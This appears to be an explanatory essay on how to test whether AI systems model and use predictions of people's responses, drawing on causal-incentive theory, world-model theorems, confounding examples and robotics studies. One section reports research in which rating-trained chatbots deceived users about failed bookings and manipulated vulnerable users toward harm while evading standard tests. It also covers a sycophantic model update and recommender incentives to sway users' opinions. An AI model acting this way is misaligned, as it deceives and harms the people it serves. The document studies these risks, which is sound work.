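When developers train the chatbot further on sample conversations, they commonly count only the errors in its own messages. This neither rewards nor penalises predicting what the user will write, so the chatbot could keep or lose that ability. It is reasonable to start by assuming that a chatbot built on a pretrained language model has at least a rough contingent model of the people it talks to, but whether it uses that model is much less certain.

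In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) conjectured that pretraining might also teach a network some of the planning it would need to use its model of human behaviour. People's actions often make sense as steps towards a goal, so a network that predicts them well might learn to infer a writer's goal, work out roughly what someone with that goal would do next, and predict that. Reinforcement learning could later redirect this planning towards a different goal by chance, without having to produce the ability to plan from scratch.

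Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, presented this as one of several possible routes. She also said a network might have a collection of useful heuristics instead of general planning. Since the conjecture could be true, knowing that a system was "trained to predict text" doesn't rule out that it can plan around people's reactions.

### A borderline case: Centaur

Centaur, which Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is harder to classify. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Each record describes the task and what happened in it, but the training loss included only errors in predicting the participants' choices.

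In one common type of experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees what each choice wins. Centaur's prediction of the next choice depends on the winnings so far. The experimenters set those winnings by computer, often at random, so the data are better than ordinary logs for learning what causes people to change their choices.

But Centaur did not set the winnings, and the participants never saw its predictions, which were its only outputs. Its human model was therefore non-contingent as Binz and colleagues used it. If a casino used the same network to compare payout schedules for its own machines, the payouts would be actions of the casino's system, and the network would supply a contingent model of gamblers. We can't tell from the training data whether Centaur's model is contingent, because that depends on what someone connects it to.

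### Rewards that depend on how people react

Suppose the gym now trains its program by reinforcement learning on members' ratings. The program varies its replies, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This variation gives better evidence of the replies' effects than the old logs did. But the reward is the same whether a reply helped the member or put her in a mood to give high ratings.

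Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective*, give a way to check for this in a diagram. The diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward and nodes for whatever else matters, with arrows for causal influence. For a system that recommends posts and gets its reward from clicks, the diagram might look like this:

```
recommended post ───► user's opinions ───► clicks (reward)
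        │                                        ▲
        └────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's opinions if it could get a different expected reward by choosing the post's effect on those opinions separately from its other effects. For a single decision, such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the opinions, to the reward, as one does here.

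Suppose the system shows one of two posts and then a second, fixed post. Post A gets clicks from 60% of users and leaves their opinions alone. Post B gets clicks from only 50% but makes users angrier. The second post gets clicks from 60% of users in their original state and from 80% of angry ones. Expected clicks per user are

A: 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20

B: 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30,

so a system that maximises clicks picks B.

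Everitt and colleagues describe a change that removes the incentive. The developers replace actual clicks with predicted clicks, and base the prediction on a model of the user's original opinions:

```
recommended post ───► user's opinions

recommended post ───► predicted clicks (reward) ◄─── model of original opinions
```

The reward no longer depends on any change the system makes to the user's opinions. With opinions held at their original state, A still scores 1.20, but B scores 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10, so the system picks A. By design, the reward now uses a human model that is non-contingent about opinions. The system can still change opinions by accident.

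The diagram describes the objective, not the trained system, so an incentive means only that influencing the person would improve the system's score on that objective. The system may not have learned how to do this, and if it has, it may not use predictions to do it.

The period over which the reward counts can also mislead an inspector. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* happens when a system changes its own future inputs, as when recommendations change who uses a site. In their simple test, one action gives more reward now and the other improves the situation the learner will face next. A learner that counts only the immediate reward should always take the first action.

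Some learners that were supposed to consider only the immediate reward nevertheless acted to improve their own future inputs. This happened when an outer process compared several learners over a longer period and copied the more successful ones, because learners that had improved their inputs did better in the comparison. In a simulated recommendation site, strong outer processes of this kind also raised performance by changing the users. Some versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed the simple test as well. The remedy was to move learners between environments regularly, so that a learner did not encounter the effects of its own earlier actions.

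For the gym, this means looking beyond the program's stated objective. If the program learns only from the rating of each reply, but managers compare ten versions every quarter and keep the one that retained the most members, the process as a whole optimises for results over a quarter. The chosen version may be good at changing members' minds over that time, although nobody trained it to do so.

### Training against simulated users

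Developers can extend the horizon deliberately by having a program play the user. According to *CollabLLM* (2025), developers typically train language models on the reward for the next reply, which encourages the models to answer an unclear request straight away rather than ask what the user wants. The paper's method instead simulates how the conversation could continue after a reply, and rewards the reply for its estimated contribution to the whole conversation.

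Suppose a member asks the gym's program for a workout plan. If it replies with a complete plan, that reply scores 0.8, but the plan assumes healthy knees, so the rest of the conversation goes badly and scores 0.2. If it asks about injuries first, the question scores 0.3 but leads to a good plan that scores 0.9. Training on the score of the next reply alone favours giving the plan immediately (0.8 against 0.3), but training on the total for the whole conversation favours asking first (1.2 against 1.0).

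*CollabLLM* reports an average of 18.5% better performance than its baselines on tasks such as writing a document together. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time users spent fell by 10.4%, so learning from simulated responses can help real users.

This set-up contains an explicit contingent human model, because the simulated user's answers depend on what the chatbot writes. But the simulator is used for training, and developers can leave it out of the finished product. The finished chatbot may have learned to predict users' answers, or it may only have learned that asking questions about vague requests is rewarded. Its habits will also suit the simulator, so if the simulated user never gets impatient, the chatbot has had no chance to learn when real users would.

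### When good performance forces a system to have a model

A trained system may have a model or only a set of habits that work. Several theorems give conditions under which habits alone would not be enough. They concern an agent's model of its environment, so they apply to models of people when people are part of that environment.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that has to make good decisions after many different changes to its environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment, and who must still judge which of them are at greatest risk. An agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. Richens and Everitt prove that if regret stays low across a large enough set of changes, the agent's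 decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. This model becomes more accurate as regret decreases.

The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff. It covers a doctor who sorts patients by risk but not one who treats them, so it leaves out the contingent case. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this assumption, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment. Both theorems still require the agent to be robust to distribution shifts, so there are no grounds for applying either to a gym program that works well only while prices, rivals and members stay as they were in training.

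Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent can pursue any goal from a large family, including goals with up to n steps in sequence. It reaches each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another. Someone who can only watch which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

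|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Suppose a free month keeps 30% of the members who ask to cancel, and δ is 0.1. If the goals run up to 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true rate. If they run to at most two steps, the estimate is only guaranteed to be within 0.68, which is useless.

The proof works by turning goals into bets. For example, the program could be told that it succeeds if it presses a left button and then has at most k of its next 100 offers accepted, or if it presses a right button and then has more than k accepted. A capable program presses the right button when k is 10 and the left button when k is 60. It switches when k is about 30, which reveals an acceptance rate of about 30%. Because this rate is the probability that members respond in a certain way to an action, a program that passes such tests has encoded a contingent model of them.

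The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and doesn't randomise. Most of these assumptions fail when the agent deals with people. Members have moods the program can't see, they learn from experience, and some leave for good.

Later proofs relax some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to environments they see only in part. For randomising agents, the bound requires δ to be below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the test goals, so an agent can fail some of them badly. Richens and colleagues had already seen signs that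 good average performance could be enough in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, but the estimates were still good when average performance on long goals was high.

Nayebi also shows the limits of these results. The estimates can be read as P(h | x, do(a)) only if we also assume that the agent's choosing an action is equivalent to setting it. Even then, they don't show what would have happened to a particular person had the agent acted differently. If 45% of members stay with an offer and 30% stay without one, the offer might have persuaded 15 in every 100 to stay, or persuaded 25 and annoyed 10 into leaving. To perform well, an agent also only has to represent the distinctions that its goals test. A system could handle long tasks in warehouses and software without needing to model customers.

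The most important limit for judging chatbots is that the result does not cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in its next step, its choices give no useful bound on the probabilities. To choose well for one step, the gym's program only has to favour the free month over a curt reply, because the free month works better. The right choice is the same whether the rates are 31% and 30% or 90% and 10%, so a fixed habit of offering the free month is enough.

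A short-sighted system can still have a contingent model. For example, a chatbot trained only on the rating of each reply may have kept one from pretraining. The theorem implies only that good performance on one-step tasks is no evidence of such a model. For long tasks, the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, as Richens and colleagues make clear.

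### User ratings and vulnerable users

An experiment on chatbots shows how hard it can be to tell a model of human behaviour from a habit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Each conversation lasted one or two turns. After each round of conversations, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth as "thumbs up" and the lowest-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down", and adjusted the chatbot to favour the former.

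The chatbot quickly learned to do harm where harm got good ratings. When a booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It also encouraged users with an addiction when they wanted encouragement.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then included only some vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change, which is a good reason to examine the training set-up as well as test scores.

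Two follow-up experiments help show what the chatbot had learned. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In the other, vulnerable and ordinary users began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. After training, 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with ordinary users.

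The results are equally consistent with a contingent model and a habit. The chatbot might predict that a user who likes red will respond well to encouragement and choose its reply accordingly, or it might have a habit of encouraging users who like red, which requires no prediction. Nothing in ordinary text suggests that people who like red welcome bad advice, so the chatbot must have learned the link from the ratings, which reward the habit as much as the prediction. The chatbot could also be sorting users in conversation by habit, for example by encouraging anyone whose second message sounds eager.

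Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning often expressed a willingness to manipulate vulnerable users, nearly always supposedly for their own good. This looks like evidence that the chatbot planned around people's reactions, but the researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They think training distorted the reasoning so that it justified whatever had earned high ratings.

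The habit is the simpler explanation. The training made well-rated replies more likely but never required the system to predict how a user would react. Because replies counted over only one or two turns, the system also had little pressure to plan. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can produce influence aimed at particular people, but it doesn't show that a contingent model guided that influence. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, where a contingent model would be more useful, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over the shorter conversations.

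All of these users were simulated. A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes probably weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The explanation concerns flattery of users in general, which a chatbot can learn without distinguishing between users.

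## Testing whether predictions change with the system's actions

The training set-up shows what a system could have learned about how people respond to it, but finding out what it did learn requires querying it. In the paired-action test, an evaluator gets the system's predictions under two different actions, with everything else the same, and compares the difference between them with the difference in what people actually do.

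### The paired-action test

Take a shop whose program predicts whether a customer will buy a coat. The shop can send the customer a message first. The test has six steps:

1. Choose two actions, and fix the people, the behaviour and the period. Here the actions are sending the message and sending nothing, and the behaviour is buying a coat within a week.
2. Take a real customer and give the program everything it would normally observe about them up to that moment.
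3. Ask for the prediction with the message and then without it, changing nothing else.
4. Record the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many customers.
6. Assign the message at random within a new group of similar customers. Compare its effect on how many buy with the effect the program predicted.

The first five steps show whether the human model is contingent, and they require only access to the program. The sixth shows whether the model predicts the effect correctly, which requires real customers and a week's wait.

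If the program gives probabilities, step 3 takes two queries. A language model that writes out the customer's reply has to write it many times for each action. With 200 replies per action, about half of them agreeing to buy, the share that agrees will typically differ between the two actions by about 5 percentage points by chance. Comparing the message with a reworded version that means the same also helps. If the prediction changes as much between the two wordings as between message and silence, the model is reacting to the wording.

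Testers should keep the individual differences from step 5 as well as their average, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average, as they did with the language app's e-mails. Testers can't check a single customer's difference directly, but they can sort customers by predicted effect and see whether the message works better on the half with the higher predictions.

The sixth step can require a lot of people. If 35% of customers buy without the message and 40% buy with it, a test with two groups of 1,000 estimates the difference to within about 4 percentage points either way. That is enough to distinguish a 5-point effect from a 35-point one, but barely enough to distinguish it from no effect. With two groups of 10,000, the margin would narrow to about 1.3 points.

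### Measuring how strongly predictions depend on actions

A simple difference works for two actions and a yes-or-no behaviour. But a car can follow many paths, and the driver behind can respond in many ways, so driving researchers need a summary measure. Tolstaya and colleagues call predicting one road user's path given another's *conditional behaviour prediction*. They measure interactivity with the mutual information introduced in the first section, which they build from simpler quantities.

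Suppose a driverless car changes lane in 20% of moments like the present one. The van behind brakes with probability 0.9 if the car changes lane and 0.1 if it doesn't. The marginal prediction of braking is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

If the car changes lane and the van brakes, knowing about the lane change has raised the log-probability of what happened by ln 0.9 − ln 0.26 = 1.24. Before anyone knows what the van will do, the expected size of this shift measures the influence of a single action:

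Lane change: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.26) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.74) = 0.92

Staying in lane: 0.1 ln(0.1/0.26) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.74) = 0.08.

The interactivity score averages these over the car's actions:

I = 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.25.

The total uncertainty about whether the van will brake is 0.57 on the same scale, so the car's choice accounts for more than 40% of it.

The average can hide a strong response to a rare action. If the car changed lane in only 1% of such moments, the score would fall to about 0.02, even though the van would respond to a lane change exactly as before. The figure for each action is therefore more useful for judging what a system could make people do.

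For real paths, Tolstaya and colleagues approximate the score using the car's six most likely paths. Across nearly 9 million pairs of vehicles, high scores tended to go with large gains in accuracy from knowing the other vehicle's path. The score therefore identifies pairs whose movements are related, but it doesn't show that one vehicle affects the other. It is also symmetric, so it is the same for the car's influence on the van as for the van's influence on the car.

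One high-scoring pair was two cars slowing down side by side because a traffic light had changed. Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't tell correlation from causation here. Suppose the light turns red half the time, and each driver slows with probability 0.95 if it does and 0.05 if it doesn't, regardless of what the other car does. The probability that one car slows is then 0.905 if the other slows and 0.095 if it doesn't. The score is 0.38, higher than for the lane change, though neither driver affects the other.

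Tolstaya and colleagues suggest checking how likely a path is before using it as a query, because the model may be unreliable for unusual ones. That check would not help here, since slowing down at a junction is common.

### When the logs exaggerate an effect

The coat shop can make the same mistake. Suppose it has 1,000 keen customers and 1,000 reluctant ones. Without a message, a keen customer buys with probability 0.60 and a reluctant one with probability 0.10. The message raises each probability by 0.05. Employees have been sending it to customers who seem interested, so 80% of the keen customers and 20% of the reluctant ones get it.

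| | Keen customers | Reluctant customers | All | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Message** | 800, of whom 520 buy | 200, of whom 30 buy | 1,000, of whom 550 buy | 55% |
| **No message** | 200, of whom 120 buy | 800, of whom 80 buy | 1,000, of whom 200 buy | 20% |

The logs suggest an effect of 35 percentage points, but the true effect is 5. The other 30 points come from differences between the customers in the two groups. Without any messages, 50% of the first group would have bought, compared with 20% of the second.

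A program that learns from these logs without data on who is keen predicts a 55% chance of buying with the message and 20% without it. It passes the first five steps easily, because its prediction changes a lot when the tester swaps the action. It also predicts new logs accurately, as long as the same employees keep choosing who gets the message. But when the shop assigns the message at random, 40% buy with it and 35% without it. The interactivity score is also misleading, because it is about fifty times higher in the logs (0.067) than under random assignment (0.0013).

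If the shop earns 10 on each coat and a message costs 1, the program predicts that each message will bring in an extra 3.50. It actually brings in 0.50, so the shop loses 0.50 per message. Confounding can also reverse an effect. If employees had messaged 80% of the reluctant customers and 20% of the keen ones, 25% of the messaged customers in the logs would have bought a coat, compared with 50% of the others. The program would then predict that a message makes customers less likely to buy, when it actually makes them more likely to.

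*Space as an Interventional Invariant* (2026) sets out two conditions under which predictions learned from logs also hold for actions the system sets. First, no unobserved factor may influence both the choice of action and what happens next. Second, every available action must have had some minimum probability of being chosen in every situation in the logs.

If the shop records who is keen, it can meet the first condition. The program can then compare customers within each group. It finds 65% against 60% among keen customers and 15% against 10% among reluctant ones. Weighting the two groups equally gives the correct 40% and 35%. But if employees had messaged every keen customer and no reluctant one, the logs would fail the second condition, like those of the gym that made its offer only to long-standing members.

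A tester can check the second condition by counting cases. The first is harder to check, because the logs don't contain the factor that would violate it. Assigning actions at random solves this, because the choice of action then doesn't depend on anything about the customer. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) recommend controlled experiments, natural experiments and interactive simulation where possible in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*. A fault that stopped half the shop's messages from going out, regardless of the recipient, would be a natural experiment.

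### Conditional and interventional prediction on the road

A driverless car's planner may use a conditional model to predict how other drivers would react to its plans. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) argues that such models can be overconfident about the car's influence on others, which makes them risky to use for planning. The paper proposes treating the planned path as an intervention instead.

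Suppose half of all van drivers let cars merge in front of them, and human drivers merge only after they see the van slow down. In the logs, the van makes room in nearly every merge, so a conditional model predicts that the van will make room if the car merges. But if the planner sends the car into the gap without waiting for the van to slow down, half the van drivers it meets won't want to let it in. Some will brake to avoid a crash, but the logs contain little evidence about how many.

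Giving the model a complete future path can make the problem worse, because the end of the path reveals what happened along the way. If the car is safely in front of the van after three seconds, the van probably made room in the first second. *MotionLM* (2023), which predicts traffic step by step, compared two ways of supplying the path. In "temporally causal" conditioning, each prediction can use only the part of the other vehicle's path that has already happened, while "acausal" conditioning lets it use the rest as well.

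On recorded driving, acausal conditioning was more accurate than temporally causal conditioning, scoring 0.427 against 0.410 on soft mAP, where higher is better. *MotionLM* nevertheless describes causal conditioning as especially important for judging whether a driverless car's plans are safe. When one car follows another, the car in front usually causes the one behind to brake. An acausal model can also learn the reverse association and predict that the car in front will brake because the one behind is about to. A planner in the rear car could then treat braking as a way to slow the car ahead. High accuracy on logs therefore can't replace the sixth step of the test, because the more accurate predictor here is worse for planning.

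*Driver-WM* (2026) likewise separates a model's sensitivity from its accuracy. It predicts the movements of a driver's body from the traffic outside the car. Removing the traffic information, or giving it too much weight, changed the predictions and moved them further from the driver's recorded movements. This loss of accuracy is better evidence than a change alone, because it shows that the traffic information helped. But the comparison still uses recorded behaviour, so it wouldn't expose a common cause like the traffic light.

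### A robot that can influence its partner

The full test is easy to run in simulation, because researchers can choose the robot's actions at random and replay the same moment with a different action. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) uses a simulation to study when it matters whether a robot's model of the human is contingent. A robot arm and a simulated human arm each reach for one of four objects on a table, two mugs and two bottles. The human wants a different type of object from the robot, so it may switch to a mug if the robot seems to be reaching for a bottle. The robot can therefore influence the human by moving early.

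The researchers trained two predictors. The marginal one received the recent movements of both arms and the positions of the objects. The conditional one also received the robot's plan for the next two seconds. Because the robot's starting goals were drawn at random, the data largely avoid the coat shop's problem. Around changes in the human's goal, the error at the end of the predicted second was 0.30 for the conditional predictor and 0.40 for the marginal one. Over all the data, the errors were 0.09 for the conditional predictor and 0.12 for the marginal one. Only 2,457 of the 14,000 test moments involved a change of goal, so the overall average understates how much the robot's plan can matter.

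Pandya and colleagues then built a controller called SLIDE, which uses the conditional predictor, and compared it with others over 1,000 trials each.

| Controller and simulated human | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Prepared for the worst the human could do | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Marginal predictions | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
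| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| SLIDE, with a human who never changes goal | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE, with a human who goes for the robot's object | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

The conditional predictions made the robot about a quarter faster. The difference between 19 and 15 collisions could easily be chance. Every human in the predictor's training data had responded to the robot, so its training was misleading when a "stubborn" human never changed goal, but collisions did not increase. In one such trial, the robot first tried to make the human switch, then took another object.

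A robot using SLIDE can behave safely around a person even when it predicts their response wrongly. Pandya and colleagues suggest that this is because SLIDE guards against all the reasonably likely responses instead of relying on the most likely one. The robot's safety record therefore doesn't show whether its human model is right. The model's errors did more harm when the human headed for whatever object the robot seemed to be going for, and collisions doubled.

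In *INTERACT*, Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict where a person will reach, given where a robot arm plans to go. They trained it first on recordings of people working together, and then on 217 recordings of a person working beside a robot arm that someone else steered by remote control. This conditional model predicted people's movements better than marginal models, which don't use the robot's plan.

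But the operators followed rules that depended on what the other person did. In one task, the robot waited if the person moved first. A motionless robot in those recordings is therefore partly a sign that the person was already moving, so the model could overestimate how much the robot's stillness encourages people to move. The model's input also includes the last second of movement, which reduces the problem when the person has visibly started. Measuring the remaining error would require making the robot wait or move at random.

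### Testing the action that reaches the person

A system may alter an action after predicting the response to it. *CARE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that carries a load behind a human operator, who can walk through places the robot can't. Safety software adjusts the robot's commands to avoid collisions. The study used simulation to compare three ways of predicting how the operator would respond to possible commands. The first used the same prediction for every command, the second made a separate prediction for each unadjusted command, and the third made a separate prediction for each adjusted command.

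The operator waited an average of 0.81 seconds per trip with the first method, 0.67 with the second and 0.38 with the third. The success rate rose only from 97.67% to 98.67%, or three more trips in 300. Liu and colleagues caution that they had trained the predictor on adjusted commands, so the second method also gave it unfamiliar inputs.

The same applies to testing a chatbot whose replies pass through a filter. If the filter softens the wording, the tester should ask how users would respond to the softened version, because that is the one they read.

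The result also depends on which actions the tester compares. The predictor in *CARE* responds only to how far a command moves the robot along the operator's route. A tester who replaced a step to the left with an equal step to the right would find no change in the prediction and might conclude that the model was non-contingent. Replacing a step forward with a stop would change the prediction, showing that the model is contingent.

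A prediction that is correct for one action may not hold for a similar one. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) describe *INTERACT*, a driving planner unrelated to the robot model of the same name. It predicts how traffic would respond to each of five rough plans, then refines the plans without making new predictions. A penalty keeps the refined plans close to the originals. Without the penalty, the simulated car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time gap fell by 6.3 points on one set of scenarios and 6.7 on another. They attribute this fall to the planner relying on its original predictions after changing the plans too much.

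Distelzweig and colleagues also measured how much conditioning helped the planner. On a varied set of hard scenarios, replacing the conditioned predictions with unconditioned ones raised the driving score by only 0.14 points out of 100. On 30 lane changes, where the car needs others to make room, the same replacement lowered the score by 4.36 points. The car didn't collide more often, but it made less progress. A test that used mostly ordinary driving would have shown almost no benefit from a contingent model.

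### Sequence models that treat their own output as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* uses a game to illustrate the delusions, mentioned in the first section, that sequence models can form when they treat their own output as evidence. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the one with the prize. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but it never sees where the prize is before a box is opened.

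The model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Then the model has to play. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts that it will find the prize with certainty. The right probability is one half. With θ for the location of the prize, the two calculations are

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

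P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½.

The two calculations differ only in the probability of each location, which the first updates after the choice and the second does not.

In the coat shop, the hidden fact is whether a customer is keen. Suppose a language model has learned from the employees' messages and now writes its own to customers chosen at random. Half of these customers are keen. But 80% of the customers whom employees messaged were keen, so a model that treats its own message as evidence predicts a sale with probability

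0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.55.

If it treats the message as an intervention, the probability is

0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.40.

These figures are the same as those in the logs and under random assignment. A sequence model's self-delusion is therefore confounding in which the model's own output replaces the employees' messages.

The error can grow as the model writes more. Suppose employees decided separately whether to send each message, and were always four times as likely to write to a keen customer as to a reluctant one. After writing one message, the model estimates the odds that the customer is keen at 4 to 1. After three, it estimates them at 64 to 1, although the customer has not replied and the correct odds are still even. *Shaking the foundations* states that a system can't learn from its own actions, "but only from their effects".

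This suggests a further check that needs no customers. Setting an action can't change anything that happened before it, so the tester can query the model for the probability that a customer was already keen before the message. If that probability rises from 0.2 without the message to 0.8 with it, the model is treating its own action as evidence of keenness. Getting the same probability both times is weaker evidence that it isn't, because the probability the model outputs when queried might differ from the one it uses to predict sales.

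*Shaking the foundations* also warns against choosing actions by telling the model that the desired outcome has happened and letting it fill in the action. For example, the shop might ask for a message from a conversation that ended in a sale. About 85% of the sales in its logs were to keen customers, so the model would tend to write a message that suits a keen customer, even though the shop's wanting a sale is no evidence that this customer is keen.

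A long conversation may reduce the error by revealing most of the hidden fact. Training can also correct the error. *Shaking the foundations* shows that a network learns to treat actions as evidence when trained with "factual" error signals, and as interventions when trained with "counterfactual" ones.

Later sequence models of traffic deal with part of the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues' planner predicts traffic in half-second steps, and after each step it replaces the driverless car's predicted move with the planned one. Other vehicles' predicted moves can then depend on the car's past moves but not its future ones, as in *MotionLM*'s temporally causal conditioning. But the model can still treat the car's first move as a sign of something hidden, such as a light about to change. Five years after *Shaking the foundations*, Ma and colleagues still consider it an open question when action-conditioned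 models can support conclusions about untried actions.

### What the results mean

A model that gets the size of an effect wrong can still help a system influence people. The coat shop's program overestimates the effect of the message sevenfold, but it correctly predicts that the message increases sales. If messages cost nothing, it would make the same choice as a program with the correct figures. A wrong prediction in the sixth step therefore doesn't prove that a system can't steer people, although it means the system will sometimes steer them badly.

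A correct prediction has limits too, because random assignment tests only the actions, people and period in the experiment.

| Result of the test | Example from the coat shop | What it means | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | The program predicts 0.375 with or without the message | The human model is non-contingent for these two actions; if random assignment also shows no effect, it is right to be | Two actions that differ more |
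| **Right change** | It predicts 0.40 and 0.35, and random assignment gives 40% and 35% | The model is contingent and accurate for these actions and people | Whether the system uses the predictions to choose its actions |
| **Wrong change** | It predicts 0.55 and 0.20, and random assignment gives 40% and 35% | The model is contingent but has probably mistaken a sign of keenness for an effect of the message | How employees chose whom to message, and whether the program still ranks the actions correctly |
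| **Change only in familiar situations** | It is right about the usual message but predicts no effect from a new kind of offer that does affect sales | The model is contingent only for actions or people like those in its training data | More unusual actions and people, with random assignment for each |

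## Testing whether the system uses its predictions to choose

A system can predict people's behaviour correctly and still not use the prediction when it acts. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. When the researchers asked for predictions of the opponent's next move, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was right 96.8% of the time. A win scored 1 point and a loss −1, so a player who acted on those predictions would have fallen only 0.05 points a round short of perfect play. The model fell 0.97 points a round short, about as much as if it had played at random.

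This opponent never reacts to the model's moves, so the unused prediction was non-contingent. A contingent prediction can go unused for the same reason. A language model answers a question about a person in response to one prompt and chooses its next move in response to another. The question makes the model produce a prediction, but it may not produce one when it only has to choose a move.

Researchers still find similar gaps in small models newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave models short stories and asked what a character knew or believed, then what the character would do. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got the mental state right 99.4% of the time but the behaviour only 28.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two answers offered. Reminding the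 model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. These results show that a network can fail to use information it has, but they don't show how the model itself would act, because the questions were about stories.

A system can also influence people effectively without having any predictions. For example, if managers keep whichever version of the gym's program retains the most members, that version may contain a phrase that works but no information about how members would respond to a different phrase.

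### Changing how people respond

The most direct test is to change how people respond, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system's choice changes too. Suppose a museum has a chatbot that asks visitors for donations. It is built on a language model and can open with a story about a school visit or with figures on running costs. The tester takes four steps:

1. Write a prompt that describes the museum, the visitor and the two openings, and states that 12% of visitors give after the story and 8% after the figures.
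2. Write a second prompt that swaps the two percentages and is otherwise identical.
3. Ask for the chatbot's predictions under each prompt, to check that they differ.
4. Let the chatbot open a conversation under each prompt, with no feedback in between.

If the chatbot tells the story under the first prompt and gives the figures under the second, its choice depends on the information about visitors' responses. If it tells the story both times, it has not used its predictions here. If the predictions in step 3 are the same under both prompts, the change of prompt didn't work and the test can't show whether the chatbot uses its predictions.

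The tester has to look at the choice the chatbot makes before it gets any feedback, because a system that learns by trial and error would eventually switch too. To compare with the language models, Riemer and colleagues wrote a small program that learned from its winnings which move to make. Its predictions came from a separate count of the opponent's past moves. The program predicted 97.4% of moves correctly and fell only 0.08 points a round short of perfect play, but it didn't need the predictions to play well.

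The test also requires a situation in which the best choice depends on how people respond. Riemer and colleagues suggest measuring this dependence by how much a system loses if it treats one partner in the way that is best for another. At the museum, telling the story to visitors who prefer figures brings in 4 fewer gifts per 100 visitors. If the story worked best with everyone, the loss would be zero, and a system that always told the story out of habit would pass the test.

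A chatbot might also pick the opening with the higher number because it treats a higher number as a recommendation. The tester can check this by reversing the goal, for example by telling the chatbot that the donation page is broken and the museum wants as few visitors as possible to try it. A chatbot that uses its predictions should then choose the opening it predicts fewer people will respond to.

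### Tasks that require planning another's reaction

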